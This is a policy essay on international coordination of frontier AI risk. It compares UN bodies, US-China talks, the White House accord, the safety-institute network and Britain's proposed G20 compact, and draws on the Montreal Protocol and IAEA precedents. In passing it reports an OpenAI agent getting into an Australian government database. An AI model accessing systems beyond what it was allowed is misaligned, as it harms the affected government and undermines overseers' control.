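China has backed the UN track from the start and has mostly talked about capacity-building. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building by consensus, with 143 states as co-sponsors, according to Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese-language media. Foreign Minister Wang Yi followed it with a ten-point action plan in five areas, from digital infrastructure to AI safety and controllability. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, China's representative urged the members to treat capacity-building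 as a "core issue". The Panel covers it but gives more space to other topics.

China also works through groups where it has more influence. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that China was conducting its AI diplomacy through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group in Asia, while still calling for the UN to lead.

China's most ambitious project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, together with a 13-point plan that covers infrastructure and cooperation on AI safety, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The first Dialogue had closed nine days earlier. WAICO will have its headquarters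 in China and is not a UN body, so China is asking states to keep the UN at the centre while it builds a separate organisation. WAICO would conflict with the UN if it began to write rules, but needn't if it sticks to training and joint projects.

The next day China issued a chair's statement from the World AI Conference and a high-level meeting on AI governance (Xinhua, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference*, 2026). A host normally writes such a statement on its own authority, so it is better evidence of Chinese policy than of what the guests agreed to. At the conference, China's economic planning agency also released an action plan covering eight areas, including security governance.

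In October the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs hosted the Global Governance Forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Xinhua's *China hosts global governance forum to pool wisdom for better future* (2026) reports that nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and international organisations attended, including politicians, academics, businesspeople and journalists.

The seventh of the ten points in the participants' closing document, the Xiong'an Vision, is about AI. Xinhua printed the document in full in *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）发布《论坛愿景文件》* (2026). The participants wanted the UN to be the core platform for governing AI, with every country taking part on equal terms. They called for a responsible open-source ecosystem, wider access to AI services, and measures against misuse that would always keep AI under human control. They did not mention the Panel or the Dialogue and proposed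 nothing on incidents, thresholds or tests.

The Vision does not commit any government, because the participants attended as individuals and representatives of their professions. It also praises Xi Jinping's Global Governance Initiative at length, which makes it poor evidence of independent support for the Chinese position. It is useful for showing how China would like a global text on AI to read. It includes human control, but only as a principle.

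*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a global safety framework with the UN at its centre. Zeng, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the group that wrote it for the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing. The paper argues that no country can control the risks alone because models and data cross borders. It cites OECD figures in which recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of that rise must come from wider use and more press coverage. The paper also complains that export controls leave less room for cooperation.

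### Inclusion and influence

On a generous reading, China is giving poorer countries something they have asked for. Most governments can't build or test a frontier model. They ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before Geneva, and a UN forum gives them a formal equality that they lack in meetings of rich countries. China has also delivered some of what it promises. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought China had done more to build capacity through open-source models, which anyone can download, than through diplomacy.

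Some observers suspect that China uses the UN to spread its own approach to governing technology. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* argues that China promotes state control in the name of sovereignty and uses UN-led bodies to push international rules in that direction, while presenting itself as the voice of developing countries. Lovelace's remark about authoritarian regimes rests on the same view. China also has a commercial motive, since a country that trains its engineers on Chinese models will probably later buy Chinese computing power.

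The two readings are compatible. A scholarship programme can benefit both the student and the government that pays for it, and the United States also expects influence in return for access to its models. But WAICO's initial membership suggests that China's influence has limits. No Western countries and few African countries signed, and the July participants thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. Even if all 29 signatories belonged to the Group of 77 and China, they would make up less than a quarter of the bloc.

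For frontier risk, China's motives matter less than what it will agree to do. In nearly every forum it uses, China has asked for AI to stay under human control, but in Geneva it made no proposal on incidents or tests. Participants in the July discussion disagreed about how seriously Chinese officials take catastrophic risk. Some thought the officials would act only on evidence of artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Others thought that new frontier models and recent American actions had already begun to change the officials' minds.

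### Four other venues

The table sets out four arrangements that deal with parts of frontier-risk coordination outside the UN.

| Venue | Who is in | Agreed in writing | Only announced | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | United States, China | Exchange views on risks and benefits; set up a channel for incidents | "Joint guardrails"; human involvement in military decisions | Evidence, incidents |
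| White House accord | US government, six American companies | Voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight | Oversight board; minimum standards | Checkable commitments |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the European Union | Joint mission statement | Further joint work on measurement | Evidence, tests |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they accept it | Nothing | Four guardrails; new standards for discussion | Incidents, tests, checkable commitments |

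None of the four has produced a shared risk threshold. Governments have made no visible progress toward one since the Seoul summit, probably because neither the United States nor China wants to stop its own companies while the other's continue.

### The US-China dialogue and the Shenzhen talks

The United States and China said in May 2026 that they would work together on AI guardrails, but gave few details. They were slightly more specific in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses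 "AI", because President Trump dislikes the usual term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the American side of the plan.

The one-sentence agreement doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one, and it leaves open whether the channel covers accidents inside a company's laboratory. The channel could turn out to be little more than a list of telephone numbers, though some reports compared it with the nuclear hotline. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so officials may have been thinking of dangerous misunderstandings between armed forces as much as of runaway agents.

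Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe any, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

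If Bessent is right, bilateral talks have the advantage of covering the subject that resolution 79/325 excludes from the Panel and the Dialogue. They can also be faster, because two governments can agree during a state visit on a sentence that 193 governments might argue about for months.

The channel's drawback is that it excludes every other country. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, the warning was needed by Australia, which has no place in the channel. The United States could pass a warning on to its allies, but the September text has no provision for this.

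Unofficial talks have helped prepare for official cooperation. Brookings (2026) describes its long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and national security as a product of mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Participants can try out ideas before their governments have settled on a position. Brookings also concludes that managing the risks will take both bilateral and global cooperation. An organiser of such talks would be expected to think so, but the conclusion is hard to disagree with.

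### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the audits are to be independent and that the companies also promised to protect against unintended access to systems. The July attack on Hugging Face would be an example of such access. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

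Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is unimpressed by the terms and sums them up as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. That is a little harsh, because the terms set specific dates and add an outside auditor, which improves on Seoul, where nobody was responsible for checking the promises companies made. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December.

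Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors start, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows what the auditors must check. Because the accord is voluntary, the companies can also leave it.

The accord is also not an agreement between states, since no foreign government signed it, and no Chinese company is in it. It could still help with coordination if the auditors published enough for a ministry in Nairobi or Seoul to judge an American model without testing it again. If the reports go only to the companies' boards and the White House, other governments will have to take the results on trust.

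### The network of AI safety institutes

The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs.

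This venue has done the most work of the four on common tests. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group names it as a channel for joint testing of frontier models. Its members have tried the same tests in several countries and languages, which helps them find out whether a result depends on the model or on the people running the test. A shared threshold would need this kind of technical work, which is slow.

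The mission statement of the network's members doesn't oblige anyone to test a particular model or act on a result. Kenya is the only African member. China is not a member, although it has institutes that could take part. American and Chinese evaluators could therefore test the same model with different methods and reach opposite conclusions, with no agreed way to settle which was right.

The network's change of name may even help, because a network for measurement is easier for the current American administration to stay in than one for safety, and it might be easier for China to work with. But the new name covers measuring capabilities, so others would have to decide how much of a capability is too much.

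### Britain's planned Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he named the plan and gave some details (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

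The Manchester Compact would have four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth guardrail, public confidence that AI is a force for good, includes keeping AI away from people who would misuse it.

The second and third guardrails closely match incident sharing and checkable commitments. That makes the Compact the most complete plan for frontier-risk coordination that any government has put forward since the Seoul summit. But Britain has not published a draft, and no other government has agreed to one.

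Britain has resources to contribute. Its AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, including protecting schools and hospitals. Britain is also passing a law that would require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, a rule it could offer other countries as a model.

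The G20 has a better membership for this purpose than most forums because it includes the United States, China, India and the European Union. Its innovation ministers, including China's, reached a consensus statement on emerging technologies on 2 September, according to the Washington Examiner. But they agreed on worker training and policies that favour innovation, which require no concessions from the leading AI powers. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could each weaken Burnham's guardrails to something like the Delhi declaration.

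Britain said almost nothing about frontier risk at the Dialogue in July, but within three months it proposed an agreement on the subject at the G20. It seems to have decided that an agreement is more likely in the smaller forum.

### What these venues take from the UN bodies

None of the four arrangements gives the Panel or the Dialogue a formal role. In their September announcements, the two governments refer only to each other. The White House accord is domestic, and the published plan for the Manchester Compact does not mention the UN. Burnham based his warning on a letter from Britain's own institute and on conversations with the heads of AI companies, although the Panel had published a brief on loss of control ten weeks earlier.

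The Panel's brief had less influence on the US-China incident channel and the accord than the timing could suggest. The brief came out on 21 September, the United States and China announced the channel within five days, and the accord followed three days after that. Governments need more than five days to negotiate a state visit, and the attack on Hugging Face, which preceded all three, is a simpler explanation.

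The International AI Safety Report offers better evidence that a scientific report can reach policymakers in both Washington and Beijing. Participants in the July discussion noted that its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law and affect how Chinese officials track risks. They also thought that the Safety Report and the Panel's report had together brought discussions in different forums closer to a common list of dangers. The Panel could gain similar influence, but it is too new to tell.

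The Panel would be most immediately useful for providing definitions. China, Britain and the United States have each endorsed human control in some form, but they could easily mean different things by it. The Panel's September brief already defines loss of control, and officials could adopt that definition for the US-China channel or for the Compact's incident reports without accepting any UN authority. American states already have this problem on a smaller scale, and New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident so that their reports can be compared.

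One participant in the July discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate arrangements that others had made, but the parties to those arrangements have not yet agreed to this. The other participants doubted that the Assembly would achieve anything substantial in the autumn unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond when someone misuses a model with openly available weights. By the end of September the two countries had begun to cooperate on incidents, but they had not brought any of that work to the UN.

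## Whether universal membership helps or dilutes frontier-risk coordination

The United States and China agreed on their incident channel without asking any of the UN's other 191 members. It isn't clear what a country with no AI companies would have added, or whether including it would have made agreement harder. Some people worry about dilution, meaning that a forum loses attention, precision or ambition on frontier risk as it takes on more subjects and members. Others think that rules made without most of the world will be unfair and won't last. Each side is right about only some of the five coordination tasks.

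### The case that the UN dilutes frontier risk

The dilution argument combines four claims: only a few states can affect frontier AI, a wide agenda leaves less room for frontier risks, consensus encourages vague wording, and a weak UN process lets governments pretend to have acted. Hardly anyone defends all four, and some people who make parts of the argument support the Panel and the Dialogue.

Frontier AI development is largely concentrated in a few states. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The computing power used to train frontier models is even more concentrated. A chart that the commentator Dror Poleg made from Epoch AI's data attributes nearly all of it to those two countries. The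 next most important place is probably Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Taiwan is not a UN member, so even a forum of 193 states leaves out the government with authority over TSMC. But a state that cannot affect how companies build AI can still be harmed by it or used as a base by attackers.

The UN's own record gives the critics some support on the agenda. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, gave risk much more room in its original design for the Dialogue than it has now. The report proposed two meetings a year and suggested that one could focus more on opportunities and the other more on risks. One of the Dialogue's four purposes would have been the voluntary sharing of "significant AI incidents" that stretched or exceeded a state's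 capacity to respond. The version that 193 governments settled on has one meeting a year and doesn't mention incidents. Cost may explain the single meeting, but not the omission of voluntary incident sharing, which would add almost no cost to an existing meeting.

Frontier risk also dropped out of the texts of the AI summits, which began as a small group of 28 countries at Bletchley Park and grew to 87 in New Delhi. The hosts changed the subject before the new countries signed anything, so the larger membership does not appear to have caused the shift. A universal body can also have a narrow job, as the World Health Organization did when it set out to eradicate smallpox. A wide mandate does more damage than a large membership, although a mandate that every state helps to write tends to become wide.

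Supporters of the UN bodies concede that multilateral agreements are, as Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* puts it, "frequently diluted in the interest of consensus". Oweke's account of the talks on resolution 79/325 supports this. Determined opponents can also slow negotiations. Natorski writes that Russia and Iran repeatedly tried to obstruct the 2021 UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI, which UNESCO's members adopted anyway.

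Small groups can be vague too. Fourteen states and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Natorski writes that French and Canadian dominance, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate strained the partnership as it grew to 29 members, and in 2024 it tied itself more closely to the OECD.

The decision rule probably matters more than the number of members. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two groups with different values that jointly govern a dangerous AI system. A public disaster would hurt both groups, so both have reason to advocate for safety. The paper adds that involving more groups doesn't automatically help, and suggests letting each member of a diverse committee start a shutdown. Enlarging such a committee would let more people stop a dangerous system, but under UN consensus each added government could block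 a rule.

The fourth claim, that a weak process gives governments cover, is plausible but has the least evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that countries may sign safety agreements and secretly continue development through classified programmes or private companies. The economist Scott Barrett describes a related problem in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He observes that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, entered into force but would do little about greenhouse gases without the United States.

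After Geneva, the United States and China agreed on their channel within three months, and Britain, which had barely mentioned frontier risk in Geneva, proposed a G20 agreement on it. This suggests that governments did not use the Dialogue as an excuse to do less, but it doesn't prove it, because a government that quietly decided to do nothing would leave no record of the decision.

### The 118 states outside seven AI initiatives

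People who favour universal membership often cite the finding in the advisory body's report that 118 of the UN's 193 members belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives.

The advisory body chose seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–24)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
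- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministers' statement (2024)

It counted a country as a party only if the country itself had endorsed the relevant text, so membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. By this count, seven countries were in all seven initiatives, 68 were in one to six, and 118 were in none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western group.

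The count depends on which initiatives the experts chose. The G7 has seven member countries, so at most seven countries could have taken part in every initiative. The count excludes regional initiatives, UNESCO's recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI. If the experts had included the Assembly's resolutions, which passed without a vote, hardly any country would have been left out. Only the Bletchley and Seoul texts are mainly about frontier risk.

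The number is also out of date. In 2024, 75 countries were in at least one of the seven initiatives. Since 87 countries have endorsed the New Delhi declaration, at least 12 of them must have come from the 118, assuming they are all UN members. This is limited progress, because endorsing the declaration commits them to almost nothing on frontier risk. Despite these faults, the count shows that nearly all of Africa and most of Asia had no part in writing the texts that richer countries treat as the basis of AI governance.

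### The case for universal membership

The most common argument for universal membership is that harm from AI crosses borders. The advisory body wants global governance so that countries can respond to incidents involving several jurisdictions, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group regards cooperation as the most rational choice. The premise is true. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, and the next one could get into a database in a country with no computer emergency team. But OpenAI and the American government could have prevented the intrusion alone. Because harm crosses borders, every country has an interest in the result and a good claim to be warned, but not every country is needed for prevention.

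A second argument is about consent. A UN press release, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, warns that the effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, write that rules made by a few countries spread to the rest, citing the "Brussels Effect", in which European Union rules become the standard elsewhere. They argue that the countries adopting these rules end up with frameworks that overlook their own conditions.

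This is a strong argument about AI rules in general, but it creates a difficulty for frontier risk. The African Union's AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, sorts risks into four groups: environmental, system-level (such as bias and weak data protection), structural (such as unemployment) and risks to African values. The list does not include loss of control or biological weapons. If African governments had a larger say, they would reasonably ask for more time on the strategy's four groups of risk, which would leave less time for the most advanced models. Supporters of universal membership may be describing this same shift in the agenda when they speak of consent, as may critics when they speak of dilution.

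Formal membership can also fall well short of real consent. In a 2006 chapter published by the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Heather Baser found that most developing countries lacked the capacity to take part in negotiations on global problems or to carry out the results. A delegate who cannot judge a testing proposal can still agree to it, but that agreement has little value.

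Countries that seem irrelevant now may also host data centres or developers later. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects countries outside the United States, China and Europe to have around 11% of the world's AI computing power by 2031, about twice Europe's share. Some already matter. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, and Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. According to Epoch AI's study of smuggling, American export controls also generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power in other countries. An agreement that ignored these countries could push risky work into them. This is a good reason to bring in perhaps ten or twenty more states and let others join as they become important, but a weaker reason to include all 193 from the start.

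Finally, a UN mandate doesn't depend on one host. The GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, describes how the United States and Britain turned from leading global discussions of AI safety to more inward-looking policies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a domestic example, a 2023 American order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. That requirement disappeared when the administration changed. The AI summits went from warning of catastrophe to leaving frontier risk off the list of priorities in 15 months. No single government could redirect the Panel or the Dialogue this way, because only the Assembly can end or rewrite their mandates. But states never named frontier risk in the UN mandate, so the mandate's stability doesn't guarantee that the topic will stay on the agenda.

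### Barrett's typology applied to AI

Barrett's work helps explain why both sides can be right. He studies global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped provide them, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. How strong that temptation is, and how many countries must resist it, dep ­end on the problem.

Some problems depend on the weakest participant. A disease isn't eradicated until every country has eliminated it, so one country's failure can undo the others' work. Other problems depend on total effort. A tonne of greenhouse gas does the same harm wherever it comes from, so large cuts in some countries can make up for small ones elsewhere. A few depend on a single best effort, such as inventing a polio vaccine that the whole world can then use. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) gives a separate chapter to mutual restraint, in which states agree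 on what not to do. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, researchers had begun to sort AI problems in a similar way by 2022, although they paid most attention to races between developers.

Misuse of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, falls into two of these groups, depending on the stage. Before release, the few developers able to build such a model all have to hold back, because one release makes the others' caution pointless, but nobody else needs to do anything. After release, defence depends on whoever has the weakest safeguards. Someone who wants help making a pathogen can order DNA from a country that doesn't check orders, and a criminal can use a hospital network with old software to break into other networks.

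At that later stage, capacity-building is a safety measure, and rich countries may find it worth paying for. Such spending can pay off well, as it did with smallpox. Barrett reports that international assistance for eradicating the disease came to about $98 million in total. The United States alone then saved about $150 million a year. Eradication was a better investment than AI defence will be, though, because countries could eventually stop vaccinating against smallpox, while defenders will have to keep updating their systems for as long as attackers have new models.

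Incident response depends mostly on total effort, since each report adds to what others know. Barrett describes how Chinese authorities kept secret the outbreak of SARS, the lung disease that spread from China in 2003. They had no legal duty to report it, because the international rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A list of reportable AI incidents could go out of date in the same way, so defining them by severity would be safer. Barrett also points out that the World Health Organization's regulations bind every member that doesn't explicitly opt out. States could use that default for AI incidents if they ever negotiated binding rules.

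The risk that a leading developer loses control of its AI calls for mutual restraint by very few countries. Barrett's example of restraint between two countries is the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes. Each can promise to cut pollution only as long as the other does, and the threat is believable because a country would want to pollute again if its neighbour cheated. The threat becomes harder to believe as more countries join. If one of 100 members cheats, the other 99 would hurt themselves by abandoning the agreement, so they probably won't. The United States and China would be more like the two lake neighbours if each could see what the other's developers are doing, but at present neither can see much.

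### A numerical example

Suppose states want two agreements. The first requires each member to ensure that developers on its territory apply certain safeguards before training a very powerful model. Its reach depends roughly on the share of the world's AI computing power located in member states. The second requires each member to report AI-driven attacks on its own systems. If an attack hits three UN members chosen at random, the members of the second agreement hear about it if at least one of the three has joined.

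The table uses Epoch AI's shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China, which leaves 18% for everyone else.

| Who joins | Computing power under the safeguards agreement | Chance that members hear of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | 82% | 3% |
| 40 other states | At most 18% | 50% |
| 120 other states | At most 18% | 95% |
| All 193 members | Nearly 100% | 100% |

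For safeguards, two countries achieve more than four times as much coverage as the other 191 could together. Adding those 191 raises coverage by 18 percentage points, an average of less than a tenth of a point each. For warnings from victims, two countries are nearly useless, but 120 are almost as useful as all 193.

The figures are rough. Attackers don't pick countries at random, and American and Chinese companies are attractive targets, so 3% is too low. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to frontier development because, as Epoch AI has pointed out, the leading developers don't use much of it themselves. The shares also vary with the method. China's share is higher when measured by number of chips, at about 18%, because many of its chips are weaker (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). An older Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, gave China 15% of the performance of the world's large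 AI clusters.

None of these corrections would reverse the result, and some strengthen it. The American share of newly acquired computing power reportedly rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, including data centres abroad that the US government can influence.

The other tasks need groups of different sizes. Assessing evidence is close to a single best effort, since one good report can inform every government. The International AI Safety Report did most of this before the Panel existed, so universal membership mainly makes governments more likely to accept the findings. Common tests are more like the standards that let aircraft from different countries communicate with the same control tower. They become more useful as more countries adopt them, and nobody has to force a country to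 use them, so a small group can start and let others join. The danger is that everyone gets stuck with a bad test, as typists did with the QWERTY keyboard in one of Barrett's examples.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent for starting small. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty to protect the ozone layer, and by 2009 every UN member had joined. Barrett credits it with eliminating almost 100 harmful chemicals.

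To attract the rest, its members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out and, from 1990, compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying. The Kyoto Protocol also put its limits on a small group, but without comparable pressure on outsiders. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, notes that Kyoto bound only the 38 wealthiest countries, which gave more than 150 others a reason to let them do the work. Starting with a small group is evidently not enough unless outsiders gain by joining or lose by staying out.

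A similar agreement on frontier AI could limit outsiders' access to advanced chips or models and pay for testing and cyber defence in countries that joined. Malaysia, for example, might accept inspections of its data centres in return for a reliable supply of chips.

The analogy with the Montreal Protocol fails on cost. Times Higher Education's *Prisoners to me, me, me*, another review of Barrett's work, lists the modest cost to industrialised countries among the reasons for Montreal's success, and Anomaly stresses that the chemicals had fairly cheap substitutes. A company told not to train its next model has no cheap substitute for it. A molecule of an ozone-destroying gas is also as harmful now as it was in 1987, whereas a threshold for dangerous models would need constant revision because the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI.

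Trade pressure would also be harder to apply. Withholding chips would work on Malaysia, but nobody can cut the United States off from American chips. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips because of their rivalry, so China would probably see a safety restriction as more of the same. Smugglers also evade the restrictions. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power.

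### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency has about 180 members, but its 35-member Board of Governors makes most of its decisions. The outgoing Board fills 13 of the seats, mainly with the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 from the world's regions. The Board can decide by vote, so one member cannot block a decision.

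This arrangement addresses both sides' concerns fairly well. The states with the most expertise always take part, and the rest have a say in who joins them. The agency also offers a bargain that developing countries would recognise. It helps members use nuclear technology for energy, medicine and farming, while its inspectors check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. This suggests that a universal forum can respond quickly to an incident that alarms governments enough. The attack on Hugging Face evidently did not alarm them enough to prompt a similar response.

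Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a container, but anyone with access to an AI model's weights can copy them onto a drive. Private companies, not governments, hold most frontier models. The most serious difference is who gets inspected. The five countries that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers don't have to open their weapons programmes to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose main task is to stop other countries from building their own weapons. With frontier AI, much of the danger lies with the leading developers. An AI agency on the same model would inspect countries such as Brazil but not the leading developers in California.

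The agency also had the support of both superpowers at its founding. The United States now rejects any comparable international authority over AI, so the agency's founding is a poor guide to what states could build in the next few years.

### Proposals for dividing the work

Several people have proposed sharing the work among different bodies. Natorski cites a 2023 proposal by Ho and colleagues for four international institutions, which would separately establish scientific positions, set norms and standards, widen access, and work on safety. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends spreading efforts across many centres, so that a failure in one doesn't stop the others.

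Proposals differ on the UN's role. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group wants the UN at the core, connecting existing institutions. Global Solutions Initiative wants to bring the AI summits into the UN process. The advisory body proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to act as "glue" between initiatives. It also proposed an exchange where standards organisations, companies and members of the scientific panel would keep a register of definitions and methods for evaluating AI. Resolution 79/325 does not include this exchange, which would have given the UN a useful technical job without giving it power over anyone.

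A workable division of labor would give the UN the tasks that benefit from wide membership. The Panel would assess the evidence and supply a common definition of an incident. Any state could report an attack and receive warnings about other attacks. A smaller group would set thresholds and run tests. It would need to include the United States and China, the other countries with leading developers or chip factories, and a few with good testing institutes. Once a year it would present its results at the Dialogue, where other governments could question it.

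The obvious objection is that this asks some 180 countries to approve what a smaller group has already decided. If the wider membership elected some of that group's members, as it does at the International Atomic Energy Agency, a country like Kenya could help set thresholds. The group could also promise every state the test results for models in use on its territory. Countries still wouldn't have an equal say, but most now have no say when OpenAI or DeepSeek decides that a model is safe to release.

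Developing countries might object that they would lose their bargaining power under a division of labour. As long as safety and capacity-building are negotiated together, they can withhold agreement on safety until they get capacity-building. If the two were separated, the countries that care most about thresholds could agree on them without offering anything in return. One reply, suggested by the Montreal Protocol, is to write the payments into the safety agreement itself. The agreement would then include money for cyber defence, and rich countries would have their own reasons to keep paying, since attackers look for the weakest network.

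American officials dislike UN involvement, and even an annual presentation might put them off, so someone worried about dilution could ask why the smaller group should deal with the UN at all. But the link could be very light. The group could use the Panel's definitions without asking permission, and its members could speak at the Dialogue as individual governments. The United States has sent officials to UN meetings on AI while rejecting UN authority, so it might tolerate this much. The link would still be easy to break, because it would depend on that tolerance and a future administration could stop attending.

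The strongest objection to relying on a small group is that no suitable group exists. Venues outside the UN have some of the right members for some of the tasks, but none has both the United States and China working on thresholds or tests, and the UN cannot make the two countries do so.
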